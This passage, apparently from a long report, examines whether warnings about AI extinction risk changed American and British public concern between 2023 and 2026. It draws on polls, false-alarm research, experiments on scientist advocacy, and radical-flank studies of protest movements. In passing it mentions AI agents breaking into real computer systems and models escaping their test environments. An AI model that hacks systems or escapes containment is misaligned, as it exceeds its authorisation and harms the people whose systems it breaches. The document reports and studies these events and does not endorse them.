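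YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Both groups had lived through the same resignations, letters and interviews. If the warnings alone had caused the rise, concern among conservatives would presumably have risen at least a little. Party politics may have mattered more, since President Trump had made AI an economic priority and dismissed fears about it. The two measurements are also three years apart, which is far too long to connect the rise with anything that happened in one week of September.

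### The jump in 2023

Americans became more concerned about AI in general during 2023. The Pew Research Center (2026) regularly asks them whether they are more excited or more concerned about the growing use of AI. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022, before the letter, to 52% in early August 2023, a change far too large to be chance.

But the two polls were more than seven months apart. The first was taken about two weeks after ChatGPT's release. GPT-4 and all of that spring's warnings, from the pause letter to the one-sentence statement, came out before the second. Someone worried only about losing their job would also count as concerned in Pew's results. The pause letter might account for most of the 14 points or almost none of them.

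Britain has a longer polling record, and the question asked there is more directly about extinction. Since 2016, YouGov has asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. The share choosing robots or AI was 5% in 2016 and 7% in February 2022. YouGov (2023) found that it was 17% about fifteen months later, and that no other cause on the list was chosen more often than before. YouGov connected the rise with both ChatGPT and the Center for AI Safety's statement, but the poll can't separate their effects.

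In the British poll, more people now named AI when asked how humanity might end, but the share who thought an extinction event likely in their lifetime stayed at around one in ten. Support for action grew much faster. In 2023, 64% wanted the government to make realistic plans for threats from robots and AI, 20 points more than a year earlier. Someone who wanted the warnings to lead to policy could reasonably consider that the more useful change, whichever of the year's events caused it.

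### Who said so, and other effects of wording

In April 2023, 69% of Americans in a YouGov poll supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. YouGov had told respondents that more than a thousand technology leaders had signed a letter calling for the pause, and gave the signatories' reason, "profound risks to society and humanity". This wording may have influenced the answers, which weakens the poll as proof campaigners can cite that the public agreed with the letter.

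Most people had probably never thought about a pause before, so they had little to go on except the question. In effect, YouGov gave them a one-sentence summary of the letter and asked whether they agreed. It told them that a thousand experts were in favour, but not that other experts were opposed or that American companies might lose ground to foreign ones. Some people who said yes may have been deferring to the signatories. So the 69% may be a fair estimate of how many people would support a pause just after hearing the case for it, but it is probably too high for a public that had mostly not heard it, or had also heard the replies.

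The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 adults on 14 April, partly to see whether different questions would produce results similar to YouGov's. It estimated that 72% of Americans worried about AI little or not at all, and that fewer than 10% worried a lot. Only 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% thought it was at least moderately likely within fifty. When people compared AI with other threats to humanity, about 4% chose it as the most likely.

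Although 46% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race, only about 28% worried even a fair amount about AI, most likely because the questions measure different things. People can say they are concerned about extinction because it would be terrible, yet consider it unlikely and rarely think about it. For a campaigner, the lower number is probably the better guide to how many people might act.

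Answers to questions about likelihood vary almost as much. In October 2025, a Yahoo/YouGov poll of 1,770 adults found that 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The following summer, only about a quarter of voters told The Argument, an online magazine, that they thought extinction from AI was likely. The difference between the two polls is not enough to conclude that concern fell by half.

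In another YouGov survey, from early 2026, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, slightly below the 43% for AI in June 2025. The figure for any technology should be at least as high as the figure for AI, because it should include everyone who fears that AI will do so. The difference is small enough to be chance, but people may also think of fewer dangers when a question does not name one.

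A pollster could measure the effect of mentioning the thousand signatories by leaving them out of the question for a random half of the sample. With 1,000 people in each half, a gap of more than about four percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance. Researchers could test a warning the same way, by showing Coxon's posts to a random half of their volunteers and an unrelated article to the rest, then asking everyone how concerned they were. Random assignment would make the two groups alike, on average, in every other respect. The survey of Soares's audience at Harvard had no comparison of this kind.

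Such a test would need about 4,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 43% to 46%. It would also measure a message's effect on people who read it, but most of the public never reads any particular message. If a warning raised concern by ten points among its readers and 30% of adults read it, national concern would rise by only three points, even if the effect never faded. The test would also miss what happens afterwards. In September 2026, for example, people who read Coxon's posts could also see Hubinger agree with him and Trump call the whole thing a hoax.

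### Five polls in four weeks

Several polls asked Americans about AI in the weeks after Coxon resigned. Public First interviewed 2,064 adults for *Politico*. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that 17% of them thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covered a poll for *The Economist*, and Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) at the end of the month. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) covered a poll by the Associated Press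 and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

| Poll | Date | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | Size of the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% moderate or higher |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Worry that AI will act on its own to harm people | Most are worried |
| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September | Seriousness of AI risks | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents, 29% of Republicans |
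| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% concerned |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | Pace of AI development | 64% "too fast" |

*Politico*'s 63% and Quinnipiac's 73%, two weeks apart, don't show that fear of extinction rose, because the polls asked different questions. Public First, polling for *Politico*, asked people to judge the size of a risk. Quinnipiac asked whether they were concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, which commits them to much less, partly because a threat can fail. Someone who thinks the risk is small could consistently be in Quinnipiac's 73% but not in *Politico*'s 63%.

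The polls on pausing differ for a similar reason. Public First offered two positions, and 48% chose to pause because AI was already good enough, while 31% wanted to continue. Quinnipiac offered four, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS also found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it. Many people probably want something milder than a pause but will support one if a poll offers no milder option. Support for stopping was 69% in 2023, but the lower figures since then don't show that people turned against a pause while becoming more afraid of AI.

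Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, treats the *Politico* result as a sign that the public was accepting the industry's warnings. The "now" in the title is hard to justify, because eleven months earlier the Yahoo/YouGov poll had already found that a majority of Americans (53%) thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. A smaller share, 37%, called the risk at least significant in September 2026, but the questions are too different to show a rise or a fall.

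In September, Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. The figure was 55% when it asked the same question in March, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). So opinion on this question worsened considerably before Coxon's thread and did not worsen further afterwards. The question is about daily life rather than extinction, and someone can become more afraid of superintelligence without thinking any worse of the chatbot on their phone. Still, one might expect a great wave of alarm to raise the figure a little. YouGov described concerns as "rising quickly" in the title of its report on the *Economist* poll, but the party figures it highlighted are for September alone, so they can't show whether the rise began before the thread.

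Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) put the share of people who thought AI development was too fast at 71% in May, and AP-NORC put it at 64% in October. Different organisations ran the two polls, so differences in their samples or in the answers they offered could account for this apparent shift in the companies' favour. If the share had risen by seven points instead, somebody would probably have credited Coxon with the increase.

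### What else was frightening people

Even with a perfect pair of polls, it would be hard to isolate the effect of any one episode in September 2026, because so much happened at once. Amodei's essay on slowing down came out on 12 September, the day before Public First began its interviews, and Musk and Altman soon endorsed the idea. Everyone in the *Politico* poll could therefore have heard from some of the most famous people in the industry as well as from Coxon. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* refers to "a series of warnings" that week without singling one out.

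The summer's hacking by AI agents is an even stronger rival explanation, and new details were still appearing in mid-September. Quinnipiac introduced its results by referring to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents" and did not mention a resignation. A break-in that has already happened may well persuade people who ignore forecasts. In the same poll, though, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, while only 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. Most of the public evidently did not share the field's main fear, even at the height of the publicity.

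Americans had other reasons to dislike AI too. New models kept arriving, and Gallup (2026) found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs within ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share who said AI made them angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Both results came before the thread. Ortutay and Sanders report that the anger about data centres had also reached major election campaigns by October.

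People may also discount warnings that come from the industry. In the *Politico* poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warn of extinction believed their own warnings, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. That 26% are unlikely to have become more worried because of warnings from Amodei or Altman, although they might have listened to someone who had just quit his job.

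### How much credit each episode can claim

The celebrity warnings of 2014 and 2015 can have had only a small lasting effect on the British public, at least by YouGov's measure. Hawking had warned of extinction on the BBC, but YouGov found in 2016 that only 5% of Britons chose AI as one of the three most likely ways for humanity to end, and some of them may have got the idea elsewhere. Some of the other 95% may have worried about AI but ranked nuclear war, climate change and pandemics higher. The celebrities' effect on donors and researchers is easier to show.

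There is good evidence that something raised public concern in 2023, by about 14 points on Pew's question and 10 on YouGov's British one. The pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the one-sentence statement may all have contributed. ChatGPT probably contributed more than any of them, because people could try it themselves and colleagues talked about it, but this is a judgment based on what usually changes minds, not a poll finding. Yudkowsky's *TIME* article appeared on the day the letter made the news, so their effects could not be separated in any poll of the whole public.

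The warnings between late 2023 and the summer of 2026 seem to have had little effect on general concern. Pew's figure was 52% in August 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026, though Leike and Sharma resigned and Yudkowsky and Soares published a bestseller during that period. YouGov's surveys on feelings about advances in AI also changed little, with 53% choosing "cautious" in late 2024 and 54% in spring 2026, when YouGov (2026) polled 1,099 citizens. A warning could still have changed what people feared without changing how many were afraid. The Yahoo/YouGov poll came a month after the book, but a single poll can't show whether the book affected the 53% figure.

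There is good evidence that Coxon attracted attention, but less that he changed how many people are worried. His thread may have affected which questions pollsters asked more than how people answered them. Within three weeks, several organisations had asked about AI destroying or harming people, and their results then became news. The thread could also have made people who were already worried care more. Before it, in late May and early June, only 6% of the 3,008 voters in The Argument's poll put AI among their top two issues. Repeating that question would be a better test of Coxon's effect than another poll on whether Americans are concerned.

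## Has loud warning cost the field its credibility?

People can become more worried about AI while becoming less willing to listen to those who warn about it, so a poll that measures only worry would miss the loss of trust. Critics and some nervous allies of the field have suggested several ways loud warnings could reduce trust. People may ignore later forecasts after earlier ones fail, and scientists who campaign may seem biased. Talk of extinction may also draw attention away from the harms AI already causes, help companies sell their products, or make the subject partisan. In each case, it matters whether only the speaker loses trust or colleagues who said nothing lose it too.

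### Crying wolf

In 2023 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, worried that the field had won public attention too soon. He thought AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away, but the public was hearing a much more urgent message. He imagined people looking back from 2028, when AI had brought benefits and some everyday harms but nothing close to a catastrophe. The warnings of 2023 would seem silly, and the politicians who had taken them seriously would be embarrassed. The field would need those politicians again, just when the real danger might be beginning.

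Others replied that AI would keep improving visibly even if the danger was decades away, so people who saw it do more impressive things every year would be unlikely to decide the worry had been foolish. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counterargument. Another participant was less sure, because a technology that does impressive things without hurting anyone may look useful, and people might then accuse the field of having held back something wonderful.

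By late 2026, events had come much closer to what the reply predicted. AI was making breakthroughs in mathematics, and companies had admitted that their models had broken into real computer systems. In the poll Landymore reported, most Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Few people seem to think the warnings of 2023 were premature.

Some of the newer warnings could still come to be seen as false alarms, because they include dates. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believed it "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. If that hasn't happened by 2031, the sentence won't have been wrong, but many people may remember it as a failed prediction.

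The higher the risk a forecaster claims, the more trust they should lose if a decade passes safely. Suppose a listener thinks the ten-year risk is equally likely to be 10%, as a forecaster claims, or 1%. If ten years pass safely, her confidence in the forecaster's figure should fall only from 50% to 48%, because even a 10% risk leaves a 90% chance that nothing happens. If the forecaster had said 90%, her confidence should fall from 50% to 9%. So Hubinger's estimate could lose almost no credibility after a safe decade, as long as people remember that it was about one in ten.

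If a warning of extinction comes true, nobody will be left to acknowledge it, so anyone who checks the record will find only warnings that haven't come true. The field can only use smaller incidents, such as models escaping from their test environments, to show that it was right to worry.

### What false alarms do to the next warning

Researchers have studied false alarms for decades, with mixed results. In the 1980s the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with painful shocks and then cancelled them. Each false alarm made them trust the warnings less, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment in which people received advice on whether to salt roads before a possible freeze. They followed the advice less often when 68% of the recommendations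 to salt were false alarms than when 64% were. The researchers considered the effect moderate.

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, which makes it possible to study the effects of false alarms outside the laboratory. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared areas with different false-alarm rates between 1986 and 2004. They estimated that a tornado would kill 12% to 29% more people where the rate was one standard deviation higher. They counted casualties but did not observe whether people ignored warnings.

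Surveys have produced mixed results on whether people ignore warnings after false alarms. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, note that much of the earlier research on hurricanes, tornadoes and floods found no such effect. In their own survey, a county's actual false alarm rate helped predict whether people took protective action, but the number of false alarms people thought there had been did not. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no connection between the actual rate and protective action in the southeastern United States. They concluded that fears of a complacent public "may be overblown".

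Rare and terrifying alarms may work differently from familiar ones. According to Nautilus, a siren in the small town of Carnation, Washington, falsely signaled a dam failure eight times in four years. The first time, people fled and blocked the roads. After later alarms, the mayor would drive to the evacuation site and wait, but nobody came. After a false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018, one resident said he could never trust the agency again, while others said they would be better prepared next time.

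Missed alarms also affect trust. In an experiment by Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, also described by Nautilus, people spent less on protection when forecasts often gave false alarms. When forecasts often missed extreme seasons, people stopped believing reassuring forecasts and spent more. If AI caused a serious disaster, people who had called it safe might lose far more trust than the field has risked by warning about it.

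None of these alarms is much like a warning about AI, which has no clear end and may call for governments to give up an enormously valuable technology. A tornado warning expires within hours, and people only have to go down to the basement. One lesson from volcanoes probably does carry over. According to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, people stop responding soonest when they take alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing. Fire-danger ratings avoid this by describing a raised risk rather than predicting a fire. In 2023, Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly urged the field to say openly that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive.

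### When scientists campaign

Scientists may lose trust by issuing a warning even if it doesn't prove wrong, because people may think less of scientists who campaign at all. John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested this in 2014 and published the results in 2017. They showed 1,235 Americans a short biography of an invented climate scientist and one of his Facebook posts. Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* describes six versions of the post, which ranged from reporting a recent finding to supporting a particular policy.

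Wilson's credibility hardly changed, even when he called for limits on emissions from coal power plants. It fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and then only slightly. People's trust in the scientific community hardly changed either. Kotcher concluded in *The Science of Science Advocacy* (The Scientist) that climate scientists had "considerable latitude" to advocate. But a single post is a very mild form of campaigning. One of Kotcher's colleagues points out in *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* (The Conversation) that Wilson said nothing partisan, and that people never saw the interview he was promoting.

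The nuclear result suggests that people may object more to what a scientist proposes than to the act of proposing it. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 2,453 Americans across four topics. The corrected figures, published in the paper's *Correction* (2019), show that a controversial proposal lowered the scientist's credibility on flu (an effect of −0.38), raised it on severe weather (+0.26) and made almost no difference on climate change (−0.01). By analogy, a researcher may lose a good deal of credibility by calling for airstrikes on data centres but none by calling for audits of AI models.

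More disruptive campaigning does reduce trust, including trust in the campaigner's colleagues. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) asked 636 Americans to read about two environmental scientists. One taught, did research and organised lectures. The other organised street protests and had recently been arrested for trying to block trains. On a scale from 0 to 10, people rated the credibility of the activist's findings at 6.7 and the other scientist's at 8.2. Trust in the scientists' wider field was also lower after people read about the activist, at 5.1 out of 7 instead of 5.5. In an earlier experiment, Thürmer and colleagues found that attending rallies and writing to politicians made a scientist seem only very slightly less competent.

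The field lost trust mostly among people who did not consider themselves activists. Their trust in it was 4.8 after reading about the activist scientist and 5.3 after reading about the other scientist, while activists' trust hardly differed. This is a problem for a campaign, because activists are usually the people it has already persuaded.

Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, found no such loss in a larger experiment with 2,856 Americans. They showed people an article about a protest against offshore drilling. In some versions a scientist took part or expressed support, and others mentioned no scientist. Trust in environmental scientists was the same either way, and the data were 38 times as likely if the scientist's involvement had no effect as if it had one. The two results may be compatible. Everyone in this experiment read about a protest,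 so any damage from the protest itself would have affected every group, whereas Thürmer and colleagues compared an arrested scientist with one who behaved entirely as people like scientists to behave.

The largest losses came from taking sides in an election. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, told a random half of 4,260 Americans that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Among Trump supporters, trust in the journal fell sharply, and the share who asked to read its article on whether vaccines worked against new COVID variants fell from 37% to 23%, which suggests they weren't just expressing annoyance. They also trusted American scientists in general a little less, though most of those scientists had nothing to do with the endorsement.

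| Experiment | Act | Trust in the speaker | Trust in others in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotcher and colleagues | Facebook post on climate policy | Almost no change | Almost no change |
| Dablander and colleagues | Scientist joins or supports a protest | No clear change | No change |
| Thürmer and colleagues | Scientist arrested at a blockade | Down 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations | Down 0.25 |
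| Zhang (Trump supporters) | Journal endorses Biden | Down 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations | Down 0.13 to 0.16 |

Few experiments measure trust in anyone except the speaker. These four did, and in two of them the field lost trust, roughly 15% to 45% as much as the speaker did. That loss applies to everyone in the field. If each colleague loses a quarter as much as the speaker, five colleagues together lose more than the speaker does. An advocate who considers only their own reputation will therefore underestimate the harm done by a reckless act.

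None of the four experiments was about AI, and all of them measured trust within minutes of participants reading the material. Most people who warn about AI use milder tactics than blocking trains. Someone who gives up a well-paid job to warn people may even gain trust, as Coxon seems to have done with some audiences.

### Distraction from present harms

Some researchers distrust the field because they think talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI does now, such as discrimination and misinformation. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called such stories fearmongering. *Big bang, low bar*, which replies to them, quotes a similar article in *The Washington Post* that dismissed extinction as "a purely hypothetical risk".

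Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the accusation in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI threatening humanity. Other groups read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Everyone then rated either how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

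The extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently make people less concerned about present harms. In the second experiment, one result did support the critics. People who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi were testing 69 hypotheses, and three or four would look significant by chance even if none were true. After they corrected for this, the result was borderline. In the larger third experiment, the difference was small and in the opposite direction.

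People also considered present harms more likely than catastrophe, even just after reading about extinction, so the public can apparently worry about both. But the editors of *Nature* may have been more concerned about the limited time of Senate committees and the limited money of foundations. A committee can't spend the same hour on superintelligence and biased hiring software. An experiment with headlines can't test whether warnings divert these resources. That would require counting hearings, grants or news stories on present harms before and after a major warning.

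Some campaigners think extinction is the wrong subject to lead with. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about it have "not produced sustained mobilization". They think people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is and can't connect extinction to their own lives. They report more concern when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Coxon resigned ten months after they wrote this, and the reaction to him shows that a warning of extinction can attract enormous attention. It is less clear whether he mobilised people for more than a few weeks. If Trippenbach and colleagues are right, blunt warnings may have wasted opportunities without making anyone trust the field less.

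### Is doom a sales pitch?

Another charge is that warnings of extinction are good for business. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that investors who have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI need to believe it is extraordinarily powerful. Saying that AI could end civilisation makes it sound that powerful. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, accepts that the risks can be real, but he thinks the warnings from Coxon and Amodei help to sell AI, "intentional or not".

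Serazio's claim is about the effect of the warnings, so proof that Coxon was sincere wouldn't refute it. Supporting the claim would require evidence that frightening statements attract customers or investors. Serazio's own research suggests they may not attract customers. He studied more than seventy television advertisements for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency, so the companies evidently expect customers to respond to a more cheerful message. Investors might respond differently, since they care more about how much the technology could eventually earn.

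Ball goes further and argues that the industry has set the terms of the whole debate. He doesn't accuse anyone of lying, but he thinks technology companies have promoted a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, so successfully that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves". He complains that journalists don't question it. The presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight* replied only "Wow. Oh my god." when Hinton said that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

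Ball has a point about deference, since training language models doesn't make someone an expert on how governments or armies would respond to a dangerous one. His account of where the idea came from is weaker, because Yudkowsky had published his argument by 2008, before DeepMind or OpenAI existed, and Ball himself mentions Bostrom's book. In any case, a warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it, so listeners still have to examine the argument.

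Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a narrower version of the charge. It accuses company leaders of "safety-washing", which means warning that AI could be catastrophic and then presenting themselves as the responsible people who must build it first. This assumes much less about their motives, since an executive could sincerely fear AI and still use that fear as a reason to go faster. Coxon said something close to this about Anthropic.

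The suspicion that warnings are marketing could harm people who have nothing to sell. Yudkowsky wants to shut the leading laboratories down, but to a casual listener he may sound much like an executive raising money for one. *Politico* asked respondents to its September poll only whether AI leaders were marketing their products, so the results don't show how many people also suspect campaigners and academics.

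### A partisan divide

YouGov found that concern about extinction rose among American liberals between 2023 and 2026 but stayed near 45% among conservatives. This doesn't suggest that loud warnings drove conservatives away, since that should have lowered their concern. The warnings may have persuaded some conservatives while party loyalty put others off, but the totals can't show that. The divide does make it harder to pass laws that need votes from both parties.

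President Trump has probably affected how Republicans see the subject, but his own position has changed. On 14 September 2026, the Associated Press reported that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Within three weeks he had announced a task force on superintelligence, led by his director of national intelligence. Reuters reported that in early November he told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month Bloomberg reported that he wanted to manage AI's "bad elements" carefully but opposed "any form of robust regulation".

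Trump became more willing to admit that AI carried risks, though he still opposed strict rules. The field's warnings may have contributed little to this change, since cyberattacks involving AI were in the news that autumn and candidates who wanted regulation had done well in the midterm elections. But if the warnings had made AI risk a subject Republicans couldn't raise, he would have had no reason to soften his language.

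Zhang's experiment suggests that the field could still lose Republicans' trust by endorsing Democrats. *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden damaged trust in the journal two to three times as much among Trump supporters who had thought it very unlikely to endorse anyone as among those who were sure it had made an endorsement. The field has mostly avoided taking sides, and both Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon have supported parts of its case. People who regard it as neutral would be more surprised if its best-known members endorsed a party, so it might have more to lose than an openly partisan group. It might also gain very little, since *Nature*'s endorsement hardly changed anyone's opinion of Biden or Trump.

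### Researchers and officials

Machine-learning researchers have long been suspicious of the field of AI extinction risk, but public warnings may not be the main reason. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered people who worked on extinction risk "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared the feeling to suspicion of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

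Transformer mostly blames how the field does its research. Many of the field's members publish on their own forums instead of submitting their work to journals and conferences, and they often live with, date and fund one another. Krueger has written that some claims on these forums lead established researchers to think the writers are very confident and know very little. If this is the main problem, quieter public statements wouldn't solve it, but submitting more work to outside reviewers might.

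The suspicion also seems to be fading. Saphra now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" in universities, and applications to one training programme have risen about twentyfold in three years. A few interviews and one programme can't represent all researchers, and some applicants may just want jobs at AI companies. But so many young researchers probably wouldn't try to join a field that loud warnings had made disreputable.

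Surveys of machine-learning researchers show little change in their concern about AI. Hoes and Gilardi cite one published in 2018, in which the median researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. Surveys in 2022 and 2023 also produced medians of 5%. The pause letter, Yudkowsky's article and Hinton's resignation all came between the last two. But the surveys measure how dangerous researchers think AI is, and a researcher could accept the danger without respecting the people who publicise it. Reid Hoffman criticised the pause letter's authors in that way.

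There is less evidence about officials, and most of it comes from people who were still willing to talk. The European negotiator who found the pause letter alarmist still helped to answer it, and MIRI's staff continued to receive invitations after they began calling for a shutdown. *Big bang, low bar* notes that extinction risk was under discussion in the White House and 10 Downing Street within months of the letter. But a legislator who stopped returning the field's calls would not appear in any of these records. Researchers could look for such cases by asking legislative staff, in an anonymous survey, whether they would meet a particular organisation, and again after one of its better-known allies had said something extreme.

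## Do blunt voices help or hurt the cautious ones?

A legislator who hears one campaigner demand a worldwide shutdown of AI may find the next campaigner's request for safety audits reasonable by contrast, or she may decide that both are cranks. Sociologists call either reaction a radical flank effect. The second reaction hurts the moderate because the radical's bad reputation spreads to him, much as one absurd claim lowered the Bayesian listener's trust in a whole field.

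Haines explains in *Radical Flank Effects* that a group counts as radical when outsiders doubt the legitimacy of its objectives, rhetoric or tactics. Most research has been about tactics, such as blocking roads. People who warn about AI seldom block roads. When outsiders find them extreme, it is usually because of a claim (everyone will die) or a demand (shut it all down).

Haines first studied the effect in the American civil rights movement, by looking at who gave money to which organisations between 1957 and 1970. According to Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate*, Haines found that white donors gave more to moderate organisations such as the NAACP as parts of the movement became more radical, though many people had expected them to turn against the whole movement. But donors in those years were reacting to many other things, and radicals sometimes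 turn to drastic tactics because moderates are already winning support. It is hard to tell from donation records whether the radical tactics or the support for moderates came first.

### Radical tactics and radical demands

Experiments avoid that problem. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, asked 1,116 people to read about two animal rights groups. Depending on the version people read, the first group wanted either better conditions on farms or a complete end to eating animals, and it either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic, poured blood and entrails on meat trucks and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a moderate second group and rated their support for each group on a seven-point scale.

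| Change in the first group | Support for the first group | Support for the moderate group |
|---|---|---|
| Radical tactics instead of peaceful ones | Down 0.95 | Up 0.24 |
| Radical demand instead of a mild one | Down 1.93 | No clear change |

The radical group lost twice as much support for its radical demand as for its radical tactics. The moderates gained nothing from the demand, but the tactics gained them about a quarter as much support as the radicals lost.

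The second experiment, with 1,656 people, was about climate change. The radical demand was to end all fossil fuel use within a year instead of phasing out some of it over fifteen years. The radical tactics were damaging property and throwing stones and bottles at employees' cars. These tactics raised support for a separate, moderate group from 69 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while the demand again made no clear difference to that support. In both experiments, the gain from radical tactics was small, at about 0.14 standard deviations.

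Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders judge a group's character more by what it has done than by what it says it wants. They also admit that their design made contrast more likely, because people read about the two groups within minutes of each other and could easily compare them. Someone who hears a frightening interview and then a careful one three months later may remember only that AI people are alarming.

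Two of the three researchers had already found a drawback to extreme protests. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) on what they call the activist's dilemma. Such protests attract publicity, but they made people identify less with causes as different as animal rights and opposition to abortion. The two findings are compatible, since a group can lose support while another group with the same cause gains some.

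*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports the largest experiment, in which 8,001 French people learned about a peaceful march, an occupied office, blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure, or were in a comparison group. The more extreme the protest, the less people supported the activists, the climate movement and policies such as a carbon tax. Support for a more moderate group did not rise. If the five groups were about the same size, the study had roughly a 98% chance of detecting an increase as large as the one Simpson and colleagues found, so chance is unlikely to explain why it found none.

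The results of smaller studies also conflict. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues ran two experiments with 940 people in total. Moderates gained support in the first experiment, and radicals lost support in the second. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two more experiments, with 689 people, in which extreme protests hurt the activists' image but not support for the wider movement. Moderates may therefore gain a little support from others' radical tactics, but the effect isn't reliable.

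### What happened when protesters blocked the M25

Protests by Just Stop Oil, a small British group that opposed new oil and gas licences, let researchers look for the effect outside an experiment. For a week in November 2022, its activists climbed onto gantries above the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) uses surveys of the same 1,415 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. It tended to rise most among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil.

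A United Nations climate conference was in the news during the same fortnight, so some of that rise probably had nothing to do with the motorway blockade. In Social Change Lab's surveys, each extra point of awareness of Just Stop Oil went with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Awareness rose by 0.21 points on average, which would account for about 0.02 points of the 0.06-point rise in support. By this rough estimate, the blockade explains only about a third of the rise, even if the link is causal. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil did not become keener on climate policies.

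The effect also seems to depend on the audience and to fade quickly. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* examines 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 readers' comments. When coverage of the radical group Last Generation increased, readers of left-leaning outlets became more favourable to the moderate Fridays for Future, and readers of right-leaning outlets became less favourable. Neither change appeared over longer periods.

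Opponents can encourage people to judge a cautious group by a blunt one. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) describes how a Conservative minister called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil" because Labour also opposed new oil and gas licences. In a survey of 250 people in July 2023, 83% had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people could say roughly what it wanted. Newspapers wrote much more about the licences when the group was in the news, with 106 articles in March 2023 and 1,304 in August. But public opinion moved towards the licences that summer, probably because the government was arguing for them.

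### From roadblocks to predictions of doom

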